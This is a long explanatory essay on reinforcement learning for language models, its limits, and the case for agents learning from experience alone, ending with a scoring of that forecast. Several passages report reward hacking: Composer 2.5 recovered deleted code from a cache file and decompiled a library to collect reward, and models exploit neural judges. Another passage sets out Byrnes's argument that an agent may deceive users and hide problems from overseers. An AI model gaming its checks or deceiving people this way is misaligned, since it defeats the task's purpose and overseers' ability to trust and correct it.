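The best-documented case of reinforcement learning on a language model is an older one from the Chinese company DeepSeek. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models built on DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters and was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens.

The first, R1-Zero, went straight from pretraining to RL. Developers usually have a model imitate worked solutions before RL, but DeepSeek suspected that human ways of reasoning would limit what the model could discover. DeepSeek prompted the model only to write some reasoning followed by an answer. Simple programs checked the answer and the format, and nothing evaluated the reasoning.

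For each attempt, training tries to increase this quantity:

min( ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A ) − β × D

A is the attempt's advantage. The ratio ρ is the attempt's probability under the current network divided by its probability when the model generated it. Clipping removes any benefit from making a successful attempt more than 1 + ε times as likely, so one lucky batch can't change the network too much. D measures how far the network has moved from a reference copy of itself, and its weight β was only 0.001. DeepSeek also replaced the reference copy with the latest network every 400 steps, which let the model move far from where it started. Dreamer 4's penalty, by contrast, kept that agent close to human play.

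R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps, with 16 attempts at each of 32 questions per step, or about 5.3 million attempts. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for American school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from several attempts, the score was 86.7%. The answers also grew much longer. The model increasingly checked its own work and tried other approaches, and its use of the word "wait" rose suddenly at one point in training.

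R1-Zero learned all this without demonstrations, but it started from a pretrained model. Suppose a correct program is 50 tokens long, and a network with random weights picks each token from 100,000 possibilities. Its chance of writing that program is 1 in 10²⁵⁰. All 16 attempts would fail, every advantage would be zero, and the network would learn nothing. In Breakout, by contrast, random paddle movements sometimes hit the ball, so an untrained network gets some reward to learn from. DeepSeek similarly attributes R1-Zero's success to the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining data, which meant the base model could already produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

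R1-Zero's answers were hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. DeepSeek alternated imitation with RL to make a more useful model, R1. The table gives percentage scores on AIME and on IF-Eval, which tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Model | Latest stage of training | AIME 2024 | IF-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | RL only | 77.9 | 46.6 |
| R1, first stage | Imitation of thousands of examples | 59.0 | 71.7 |
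| R1, second stage | RL | 74.0 | 72.0 |
| R1, third stage | Imitation of about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 |
| R1, final | RL, with rewards for helpfulness and safety added | 79.8 | 83.3 |

R1-Zero was almost as good at mathematics as R1, the final model. The later stages mostly made R1 better at doing what users asked. The first set of examples came largely from R1-Zero's correct answers, which people and another model had rewritten to make them more readable. Like Gato, R1 therefore began by imitating an agent that had learned by RL.

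DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning tasks because it had found that models learn to exploit such judges during long RL runs. SIMA 2 practiced in ASKA and Genie 3 with a judge of this kind. Tests are harder to exploit, but a model can cheat on them too. During Composer 2.5's training, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover details of a function that had been deleted for the task. In another case, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a library. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools, but either workaround would have earned a reward without the model doing the programming that the task was meant to teach.

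### From about 1% to most of the training?

DeepSeek's figures suggest that RL was a small part of training in early 2025. Even if every one of R1-Zero's attempts had reached the maximum length, they would have contained about 211 billion tokens, or 1.4% of the number used in pretraining. Each token takes more computing power in RL, because the model has to generate it before training on it, but pretraining must still have used most of the computing power.

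The proportions look very different for Composer 2.5. Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and reports that 85% of the total computing power went into additional training and RL, which would be nearly six times as much as the base model took. The 85% is an upper limit on RL's share, because it includes further pretraining on code that Cursor doesn't report separately. A company that specializes in programming may also divide its computing power differently from one building a general model.

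The largest laboratories publish even less. The research firm SemiAnalysis writes that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so RL and other later training drove 18 months of improvement. If this outside analysis is right, RL can add a great deal to an unchanged base model.

More RL doesn't seem to make pretraining less important. Rush reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that when the base model predicted its pretraining data better, it also performed better after RL. Cursor is now training a larger model "from scratch" with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total computing power. Developers of language models generally use "from scratch" to mean pretraining their own base model instead of starting from somebody else's, which is very different from how DQN learned.

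### A market for places to practise

Laboratories now spend heavily on environments, as Jack Clark suggested in 2016 that they might, though few of these look like games. Barber and Denain, writing in the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people at laboratories and the startups that supply them. Typical environments include a code repository with a failing test, a copy of Airbnb's website where the agent must find the cheapest flat, and a copy of Excel.

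Most of the people who discussed prices said a single task costs between $200 and $2,000. A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and a good copy of a complicated product like Slack can cost about $300,000. Laboratories also build environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities secret. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. That is still much less than laboratories spend on computing power. OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing power for research and development in 2026.

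Suppliers have started to specialize. Halluminate, a company of nine people, builds environments for financial work. Its chief executive, Jerry Wu, told Fortune that four of the five leading American closed-model laboratories are paying customers (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Wu estimates that the environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful for training. He has an obvious interest in describing demand this way, but Scale AI, a much larger supplier of training data, wrote in February that nearly half of its new data-training projects involve RL environments.

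Task difficulty matters too, since the model learns from a task only when some of its attempts succeed and others fail. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a model to succeed in at least 2% to 3% of its attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. One suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached around 70%. Some tasks that start at 0% become learnable after the model has practised on easier ones.

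### Does RL add abilities or draw them out?

If RL can only reinforce attempts that the model already makes, it may not be able to teach the model anything new. Yue and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025). They compared RL-trained models with their own base models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning, and gave each model many attempts at every question. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of questions that a model gets right at least once in k attempts. For a question that the model answers correctly with probability p on each attempt:

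pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With one attempt, the RL-trained models did better. With a large number of attempts, the base models did.

For example, suppose a test has two questions. The base model gets the first right 30% of the time and the second 2% of the time. After RL, the rates are 90% and 0%, so the average score on a single attempt rises from 16% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each question, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the RL-trained model would solve only the first. RL could plausibly have this effect because rare successes are easy to miss. At a success rate of 2%, 72% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no success, so the method that sometimes works would get little reinforcement, and training on other questions might make the model stop using it.

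Yue and colleagues also found that the base models could already generate the reasoning in the RL-trained models' answers. They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what the trained model can do. Distillation, in which a model imitates a stronger one's answers, did add new ways of reasoning.

Some of the base models' successes on AIME may be luck. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get a given question right at least once in 256 attempts about 23% of the time. Luck can't easily explain the coding results, though, because randomly written code almost never passes a set of tests.

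*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) offers a stronger reply. It argues that RL can go beyond the base model in stages, using a curriculum of ordered tasks. A task that the base model never solves provides no reward at first. After RL on easier tasks, the model may solve it occasionally, and further RL can then reinforce those successes. Environment builders rely on the same effect when they include tasks that start at a 0% success rate.

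Epoch AI likewise argues that more RL lets models perform tasks they previously could not, however much computation they used when answering. It adds that when a model can already solve a task with extra computation, providing that computation is often more efficient than doing more RL. It acknowledges that there is little public data on how RL's benefits grow with scale.

DeepSeek's results are compatible with both views. The base model scored 15.6% on AIME, and training it to imitate a few thousand examples raised its score to 59%. So few examples can't have taught it much mathematics, which suggests that most of the necessary knowledge was already in the base model. But the examples came from R1-Zero, which could write them only after millions of attempts during RL.

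AlphaZero started with random weights and became superhuman, so RL isn't inherently limited to what a network can do at the start. Yue and colleagues' result probably describes the RL that language models received up to early 2025 fairly well. Language models have since received much more RL, and those experiments can't establish that the same limit still holds.

The distinction also matters less for agents than for models that answer exam questions. Suppose a task takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish about once in 38,000 attempts. If RL raises that rate to 99%, the model will finish about 37% of the time. In one sense the base model could already do the task, but it was too unreliable to use as an agent.

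### Pokémon with less and less help

Older research tested agents in games, and language models can play games too. Pokémon has been a popular choice because it takes many hours and some planning but doesn't require quick reactions. How impressive a run is depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game. Some harnesses supply only screenshots, while others add a map or information from the game's memory.

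Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 both finished early Pokémon games in 2025, but their harnesses gave them considerably more help than the best-known Claude project allowed. In that project, Claude models tried for more than a year before Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red. Opus 4.7 could queue more button presses per turn than earlier Claude models, so its turn count is a poor measure of how much better it played.

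Claude Fable 5 then completed Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, using only screenshots. Anthropic reports that its previous models had struggled with FireRed even when the harness provided extra tools. The blogger qingze repeated the experiment and, in *The Brave Wanderer*, examined where this ability came from. The model had written down the name of an item, Oak's Parcel, 141 turns before the game first showed it. qingze accepts that the result is real but credits about half of the model's fluency to memorized walkthroughs. That proportion is a guess, but the early mention of the parcel is clear evidence that some of the knowledge came from pretraining.

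Pokémon is a poor test of whether a model can cope with an environment that nobody has written about, because a model can legitimately finish the game by recalling a walkthrough.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a collection of 135 small, turn-based games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, is a better test of that. The games come with no instructions, so a player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. People can solve all of them, but the best language models initially failed almost completely. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ddxgz in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

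OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since reached 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results with two harnesses, on a set of games that are not all public. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The other, the Provider Adapter, uses OpenAI's system to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between turns and compress long histories. The table gives scores in percent at different reasoning settings.

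| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 |

Memory made more difference than the reasoning setting. With the Provider Adapter, even the version set to no reasoning beat every version that relied on its notes. The adapter contains nothing specific to these games, so it gives less outside help than a Pokémon harness that draws a map. But the lower score is fairer for comparing models from different companies, because ARC Prize gives them all the same standard harness.

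The most surprising result is how little experience Astra needed. ARC Prize had about 500 members of the public play the games, and for each level took the median number of actions among those who finished it. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than AI even after AI could solve the games. The RL agents that supplied Gato's Atari recordings had needed 200 million steps for each game. OpenAI's goal for Universe was an agent that could quickly master new environments, and a language model can now do this in these small games.

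Astra used few actions but was expensive to run. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or at least $139 a game, since it covered at most 135 games. ARC Prize paid its human players about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses.

Astra learned these games without any change to its weights. It worked out the rules as it played and wrote them down in its own shorthand, recording where objects were, what moved them and which actions to take next. In effect, it built a small world model out of symbols, whereas Genie generates pictures. In a separate test with a harness that let it run code, Astra wrote a program to solve a maze, then others to handle combat, predict guards' movements and check its predictions against what happened.

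Other developers have built this approach into the harness. Tycho, an entry on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, can have a second component write and test an executable model of the game, which Tycho then uses for planning. It scored 100% on the public games in July for $2,986. This score is weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's result, since anyone designing a harness could study those games first.

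ARC Prize doesn't regard Astra's score as proof of general AI. The ARC-AGI-3 games have fixed rules and definite goals, the same action always has the same effect, and the player has unlimited time for each turn. Slightly older general models did much worse than the small specialist Script2Play in unfamiliar games that required dodging, jumping and aiming. Working out the rules of a new environment and controlling a body within it may still be quite different skills, and ARC-AGI-3 mainly tests the first.

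## What is the case that agents learning from experience alone will still win?

GPT-6 Astra worked out unfamiliar games by playing them, but only after pretraining on a vast amount of human writing. A few prominent researchers think such pretraining helps only temporarily, or even holds agents back. They expect agents that learn mainly or entirely from their own experience to overtake language models.

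The best-known statement of this view is an essay by Silver and Sutton, *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). Both had co-written "Reward is enough", and each has since founded a company to build agents that learn from experience.

### When the human data runs out

Silver and Sutton concede that the RL agents of the 2010s mastered simulators with clear rewards but "did not leap the gap" to open-ended problems, where rewards are hard to define. Human text contains examples of an enormous range of tasks, so models that imitated it became far more general, and most researchers moved away from trial and error. Silver and Sutton argue that the field thereby lost the ability to build agents that discover things for themselves, as AlphaZero did when it found strategies that changed how people play chess and Go.

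They think imitation is reaching its limits. Strong models have used up most of the high-quality data that could still improve them, or soon will. Imitating people can make a system competent at what people already do, but new theorems and technologies aren't in the data because nobody has discovered them yet.

In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton argue that a model that can't test its ideas by experiment will become an "echo chamber of existing human knowledge", however good its reasoning is. They give the example of a model trained on human thought 5,000 years ago, which might have explained physical events by spirits, and one trained 300 years ago, which might have used Newtonian mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by running experiments and changing their minds when the results contradicted their ideas.

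Human ratings have a similar limit. An expert who judges a cake recipe by reading it may reject a strange one that would have tasted good, while someone who eats the cake can report how it tastes. Silver and Sutton call rewards "grounded" when they are based on an action's consequences. Their other examples include exam results, a patient's resting heart rate and the measured strength of a new material.

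The essay makes these arguments against relying on imitation alone, and there they are good. They are much weaker against imitation followed by practice, and mathematics has since provided a test. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous conjecture about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Like other recent AI proofs of famous problems, this one came from a system with a pretrained model. The system couldn't have copied that construction from human data, so starting with human data did not limit what it could discover.

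### A hundred thousand proofs to start with

The essay doesn't ask for agents that start from nothing. Its main example of learning from experience is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people, then generated 100 million more by practising with software that checks proofs.

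Silver and Sutton also cite DeepSeek's success with RL, which depended on a pretrained model. They say future agents will learn "predominantly" from experience, and that today's technology is already a strong enough foundation. They predict that experience will eventually dwarf human data as a source of improvement. A language model trained mostly with RL would fit that prediction quite well, and judging by Cursor's figures for Composer 2.5, some coding models may already be close to that.

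Silver and Sutton also want agents to act and learn in one continuous stream of experience. Most language models instead handle short, separate conversations and carry little over from one to the next. A health agent might follow someone's sleep, diet and activity for months, make recommendations, and adjust them based on the results. It would also learn a world model, which it could use to predict how joining a gym might affect the person's heart rate before recommending it.

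An agent with a single fixed reward, such as a lower heart rate, wouldn't be much use as a general assistant. The essay therefore suggests a neural network that chooses and combines grounded signals to suit the user's goal. If the user asks to get fitter, the reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user later seems unhappy with the results, the network would adjust the reward.

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that an agent that learns to maximize signs of a user's satisfaction may find that deceiving or pressuring the user works better than helping. Silver and Sutton accept that their scheme offers no guarantee, but argue that people could gradually correct a bad reward as problems appear. That depends on people noticing the problems, which is harder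 if the agent benefits from hiding them.

### Sutton's objection to language models

Sutton went further in *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He rejected Patel's suggested compromise that pretraining gives a model reasonable first guesses, which RL can then improve on because some of them succeed.

Sutton's argument starts with what counts as knowledge. An agent that predicts the result of an action can compare the prediction with what happens, and an agent with a reward can find out whether the action was good. A language model learns what a person would say next, but he argues that it can't find out from an ordinary conversation whether saying that was right. Without a goal, there is no right answer for its first guesses to approximate. He doesn't accept next-token prediction as a goal, because the predictions don't affect which tokens arrive.

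This describes pretraining fairly well, but not a model trained with RL to edit a codebase and rewarded if the tests pass, because that model has a goal and its actions have consequences. Patel made a similar point about models that had won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton agreed that a model can have the goal of finding a proof. But he said mathematics was different because working out the consequences of assumptions is a kind of computation, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned by observing them.

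If Sutton is right about that difference, the AI proofs of 2026 don't refute him. A better test would be a discovery that depends on experiments, or a long task in an environment the training data doesn't describe.

Sutton also said that language models don't change when something unexpected happens. In ARC-AGI-3, Astra revised its notes about a game's rules as it played, which is hard to reconcile with his claim. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton made the narrower objection that the models' weights never change while people use them. But a footnote in the essay he wrote with Silver counts "in-context" adaptation, which doesn't change the weights, as a form of reinforcement learning.

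Sutton's narrower objection still has some force. An employee becomes useful partly by picking up thousands of details about a company and its customers. Sutton wants a model to store such details in its weights. A model can keep some of them in notes, but it has to fit them into its context every time it uses them.

### Why not start with human knowledge?

Sutton has never denied that pretraining and experience could be combined, but he told Patel that starting with human knowledge, though not necessarily bad, has always turned out badly in practice. His essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) drew this conclusion from 70 years of AI research, in which methods that relied on human expertise repeatedly lost to methods that made better use of growing computing power. He guesses that researchers become attached to using human knowledge and are slow to give it up.

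Sutton's favourite example is Go. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players, first learned from human games. AlphaZero became stronger without using those games, and Sutton attributes the improvement to leaving them out.

But Go is unusually well suited to learning from scratch. When a random player plays Go against a copy of itself, one of them wins, so AlphaZero had successes to learn from in its very first games. It also had a perfect simulator, because the rules of Go fully specify how each move changes the board. In contrast, a network with random weights that tries to write a program will practically never pass a test. Human data helps most where early success is rare, which is the case for most of the work people want AI to do.

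For long tasks, Sutton's answer is temporal difference learning, a method he helped invent. The agent learns a value function V, which predicts how well things will eventually turn out from a given situation. After each step, it computes an error:

error = r + γ × V(s′) − V(s)

As in DQN's equation, r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and γ is the discount. Suppose a chess program estimates its chance of winning at 50%, captures a bishop, and then raises its estimate to 60%. The game isn't over, so r is 0. With γ at 1, the error is 0 + 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1, and training makes the capture more likely before the game ends. Sutton says someone who founds a company and sells it ten years later can likewise learn from signs of progress long before the sale.

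This is an alternative to the method DeepSeek used, which gave every token in an attempt equal credit. It might matter a great deal for tasks that take weeks. But it isn't an argument for starting from random weights, since developers can train a value function on top of a pretrained model too.

Sutton also acknowledges gaps in his own approach. When Patel asked whether RL had ever produced the amount of transfer a general agent would need, he answered, "We're not seeing transfer anywhere." He said researchers have very few automatic ways to make a network generalize well, and that deep learning uses none of them. Training on something new often damages what a network has already learned. These problems apply to DQN as much as to a language model, so his case depends on algorithms that don't yet work at scale.

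By 2026 his position sounded milder. He told Sequoia Capital that prior knowledge and learning "should be friends". He also doubts that future robots will all learn from scratch, because it would be easier to copy an experienced robot and let the copy keep learning. Only the first robot would have to start from scratch, and its successors would inherit what it had learned from experience rather than from the internet.

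### Squirrels, zebras and the human brain

Animals are the main evidence that learning from experience can work in the real world. Squirrels have no schooling, and nobody shows an infant how to move its eyes. Sutton told Patel that language is "a small veneer on the surface" and that understanding a squirrel would take us almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

Patel replied with an example from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting seals in the Arctic takes many steps, from making bait to preparing meat that won't poison anyone, and no individual could work them all out, so each generation has to imitate the previous one. Sutton accepted this but still regarded imitation as a small addition to trial and error. Yet imitation accounts for a large part of what people can do that squirrels can't, even if it may be a small addition in biological terms.

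Byrnes makes a more detailed argument from the brain in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He estimates that about 96% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, learns from scratch, meaning that it produces nothing useful until it has learned. Most of the rest provides reflexes and inborn drives, such as hunger, which work somewhat like a reward function.

In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Byrnes argues that AI researchers haven't yet found the learning method that makes the brain so capable. He expects superintelligence to come from a later, more brain-like kind of RL agent rather than from language models, perhaps suddenly and with surprisingly little computing power. His strongest evidence is that humans, whose brains ultimately produced everything in a language model's training data, invented language, science and industry without an earlier civilization's writings to imitate.

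That shows such a learning method exists, but not when anyone will find it or whether language models will by then be capable enough to make it less important. Language models might even help find it. Humanity's record is also the work of billions of people over thousands of years, nearly all of whom learned from others.

On Patel's podcast in October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who had worked on OpenAI's Universe, disputed the comparison with animals. A zebra can run within minutes of being born, which it can't have learned by trial and error. Evolution prepared it, and Karpathy sees pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution. Byrnes could answer that the inborn parts of the brain handle running, while the cortex still has to learn. They would then disagree about how much those inborn parts contribute, which neuroscience hasn't settled.

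Karpathy thought Universe had failed because an agent that presses keys and clicks at random almost never earns a reward, so it uses a huge amount of computing power and learns hardly anything. In his view the project came too early, because the agents lacked the representations that a network gets from pretraining. Developers later built agents that use a computer successfully, but they started from language models. Karpathy's diagnosis isn't just hindsight, since OpenAI had itself complained about random twitching when it launched Universe.

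### XLand and AdA

DeepMind's XLand was the most ambitious attempt to get general behaviour from RL alone. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) describes a 3D simulator that generates landscapes, objects and games for one or more players. An agent receives a first-person picture and a goal made of simple relations, such as being near a purple cube or staying out of an opponent's sight. Combining these relations produces games as different as hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

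DeepMind addressed rare rewards by continually adjusting the tasks, filtering out those that were too easy or too hard for the current agent. It also trained agents in generations, each learning partly from the best agent of the previous one. Agents in the final generation had played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds during 200 billion steps of training.

The resulting agents earned at least some reward in every generated test task that a person could do. They also did well at several hand-designed games that DeepMind had kept out of training. They adapted to some harder new tasks with 30 minutes of further training, while agents that started with random weights learned nothing. Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent had gained nothing from its earlier training, so XLand's very wide range of tasks seems to be why earlier training helped here.

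*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) introduced AdA, short for adaptive agent. DeepMind added hidden rules to XLand, so that touching one object with another might turn both into something new. The number of possible tasks rose to more than 10⁴⁰. The agent gets several attempts at each task and remembers the earlier ones. If it needs a yellow ball and there isn't one, it might bring objects together on the first attempt until a ball appears, and on the next it can go straight to the right pair.

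AdA did this with its weights fixed, in tasks it had never seen, and improved over a few attempts about as quickly as people did. Training had rewarded it for exploring first and then using what it found. This is the best evidence that an agent can learn how to learn without any human data. It is also the closest an agent trained from scratch has come to what Astra does in ARC-AGI-3.

The main weakness is that all the test tasks came from the same simulator as the training tasks, with the same kinds of objects and the same controls. The *SIMA 2* paper calls earlier agents trained from scratch brittle outside their training settings, and neither XLand nor AdA is a counterexample. The larger AdA networks also performed better when they spent the first part of training imitating a smaller teacher agent, though that agent had itself learned from experience alone.

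### Diamonds without human recordings

*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), published in Nature, describes DreamerV3. The method handled more than 150 tasks, from Atari to simulated robots, with the same settings, although it trained a new network for each task. Its most famous result was in Minecraft, where it was the first method to collect diamonds from scratch without human recordings.

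It works in a loop:

1. The agent plays the real game and stores what happens.
2. A world model learns to compress the pictures and to predict the next compressed state and the reward for each action.
3. The policy practises on sequences that the world model generates, and a value function judges how promising each situation is.
4. The improved policy plays the real game again, and the new experience corrects the world model.

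The last step matters most because it lets the world model improve as the agent gets further. Ha and Schmidhuber had proposed this step for harder tasks. If the agent learns to exploit an error in the model, its next attempt in the real game is likely to expose the error.

Every DreamerV3 agent trained in Minecraft found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at the game's 20 steps a second. Each run used one graphics processor for about nine days, while OpenAI's VPT, which first learned from human videos, used 720 for a similar time. This is an impressive result for learning from scratch, at least in efficiency.

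People still gave the agent a lot of help. It received a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, starting with a log and including each pickaxe, so the rewards outlined the steps it had to take. It could craft an item with a single action instead of working through the menus, and the team made blocks break faster because an agent that explores at random rarely holds a key down long enough. An agent rewarded only for the diamond would have faced the problem that Karpathy described.

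DreamerV3's successor, Dreamer 4, replaced practice in the real game with recordings of human play.

### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver left DeepMind in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence, a London company with more money for this idea than anyone has had before. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*, reports that the company raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. The British government's Sovereign AI (2026) fund is a backer. In September the company added six senior people it calls cofounders. Four had been Silver's colleagues at DeepMind, and three of those had worked with him on AlphaStar, an agent that beat top players at the strategy game StarCraft II.

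Ineffable Intelligence calls the system it wants to build a superlearner. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, two of the company's investors, describes the method as "No pre-training. No imitation." The agent would discover everything from motor skills to scientific ideas through its own experience. This approach is stricter than the one in the 2025 essay, in which AlphaProof started with human proofs.

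The chip company NVIDIA is working with Ineffable on its training system. In an announcement published by NVIDIA, Silver said researchers had largely solved the "easier problem" of building systems that know what people know, and that the harder problem is to build systems that discover new knowledge. According to the announcement, the superlearner will train on experience quite unlike human language, and may need new network designs and training methods.

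Ineffable has published nothing that would let outsiders judge its progress. *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026) described it as a company with "grand ambitions and no product" when it chose Google to supply its computing power in June. FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?* found no papers, benchmarks, demonstrations or timetable by mid-year, and none appear to have come out since. A few months without published results from a new laboratory is weak evidence either way, especially as its main computing cluster only started running in June.

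Sutton's company, Oak Lab, has a somewhat different plan, which exposes a problem for Ineffable. Huang and Lin write that the superlearner will learn "in a world built to teach it", which implies a simulation. Sutton and his cofounder, Khurram Javed, told Sequoia Capital that the real world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, an idea they call the big world hypothesis. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echoes, like a bat. To build a good simulator for it, engineers would first have to understand the problem, then keep correcting the simulator whenever the real drone behaved differently. He thinks agents should practise in simulations they have learned from their own experience and can correct without engineers. DreamerV3 works this way, while Genie's worlds come from recorded video.

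If people design the world the superlearner trains in, the design will give it some of their knowledge, as the list of milestones did for DreamerV3. If they don't, the agent may have to learn in the real world, where experience is slow and mistakes are expensive. Neither company has publicly explained how it will avoid both problems.

FutureSearch's median estimate for Ineffable's first public result is February 2028, and it considers games or simulated environments the most likely subject, at 33%. Silver has said that language, video and code are already "in good hands", so the company probably won't compete directly with language models at first. Agents trained from scratch have been good at games since 2013, so another superhuman game player would only add to AlphaZero's record. To support the claim that learning from experience alone will win, a superlearner would have to do something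 useful outside the world it was trained in.

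## How should the forecast of agents trained from scratch be scored?

Hardly anyone published the from-scratch forecast in full, so there is no original probability to score. The forecast also combines several claims that need to be scored separately, because some have held up much better than others.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Learning starts from nothing | Wrong so far | The leading general systems of 2026 start from pretrained networks |
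| Reward is the main teacher | Undecided | RL took a small share of the computing power for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, but perhaps most of it for Cursor's Composer 2.5 |
| Practice takes place in simulated worlds | Half right | Laboratories spend heavily on environments, but most are code repositories and copies of office software |
| The system pursues goals over many steps | Right | Agents running on Gemini 4 Argon worked towards one goal in Minecraft for 27 hours |
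| General competence appears first in agents trained from scratch | Wrong so far | GPT-3 had breadth in 2020 without acting in any environment, and no agent trained from scratch has matched it |

The part of the forecast about reward is the hardest to grade because "main" could mean several things. Pretraining probably supplied nearly all of R1-Zero's knowledge, but most of what it could do reliably in mathematics came from reward.

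The claim about general competence scores badly whether competence means breadth or the ability to finish long, varied tasks. GPT-3 achieved breadth first. The first systems to finish long, varied tasks were trained with a lot of RL, but they started as language models. AdA came closest among agents trained from scratch, but it adapted quickly only inside its own simulator.

The from-scratch forecast also scored better on its less distinctive claims. Someone who predicted in 2018 that language models would become general agents after some RL would have scored the same on reward, simulated practice and long-term goals. The two predictions differed on where learning starts and which systems become general first, and so far the from-scratch forecast looks wrong about both.

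The number of claims should also have made forecasters cautious. If each of the five had an 80% chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance of all five being true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The claims are connected, because an agent that starts from nothing has little to learn from except reward and practice, so the true figure would be higher than 33% but still well below 80%.

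### One forecaster, two scores

The Brier score measures how far a set of probabilities was from what happened:

Brier score = Σ_i (p_i − o_i)²

Here p_i is the probability the forecaster gave outcome i, and o_i is 1 if that outcome happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for putting 100% on an outcome that doesn't happen.

Suppose a forecaster gave a 70% chance that the first general AI would be an agent trained from scratch, 20% that it would be a pretrained model followed by RL, and 10% that it would be anything else. Assume for now that the strongest systems of 2026 count as the first general AI. They combine pretraining and RL, so the forecaster's score depends on how the judge classifies them.

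| Judge's label for the hybrid | From scratch (70%) | Pretrained, then RL (20%) | Anything else (10%) | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model followed by RL | 0.7² = 0.49 | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 1.14 |
| RL agent, counted with those trained from scratch | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | 0.2² = 0.04 | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.14 |

Somebody who knew nothing and gave each outcome a probability of one third would score (1/3 − 1)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)², which is 6/9 or about 0.67, whichever outcome happened. The forecaster did either much worse or much better than that, depending on the judge's label.

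With these three options, 1.14 is the right score, because the second option describes the hybrid exactly. A judge could count the hybrid under the first option only by ignoring the words "from scratch". But few people in the 2010s spelled out their options this carefully. Someone who had written just "an RL agent" beside the 70% could reasonably claim the better score.

A judge who can't decide what the forecaster meant could take a weighted average of the two scores. If w is the probability that the forecaster would have counted the hybrid as an RL agent, the expected score is 0.14w + 1.14(1 − w) = 1.14 − w. This is better than the score for a forecast of equal thirds only if w is above about 0.47.

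Scoring the forecast as two separate questions is more informative and avoids having to classify the hybrid. The forecaster gave a 90% chance that developers would train the system with RL, provided that "anything else" means systems without RL, for a score of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The forecaster also gave a 70% chance that the system would start from random weights, for a score of 0.7² + 0.7² = 0.98. A 50% forecast would score 0.5 on either question, so the forecaster was nearly perfect about the use of RL but did much worse than chance on the starting weights.

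### Verdict one: it failed

The forecast could be scored as a failure because its distinctive claim was that agents would be trained from scratch, while the leading systems start from pretrained models. DeepMind and OpenAI put years of work into agents trained from scratch, so lack of effort doesn't explain this. Direct comparisons of pretrained and random starting weights, such as the one in the RT-2 experiments, also favour pretraining.

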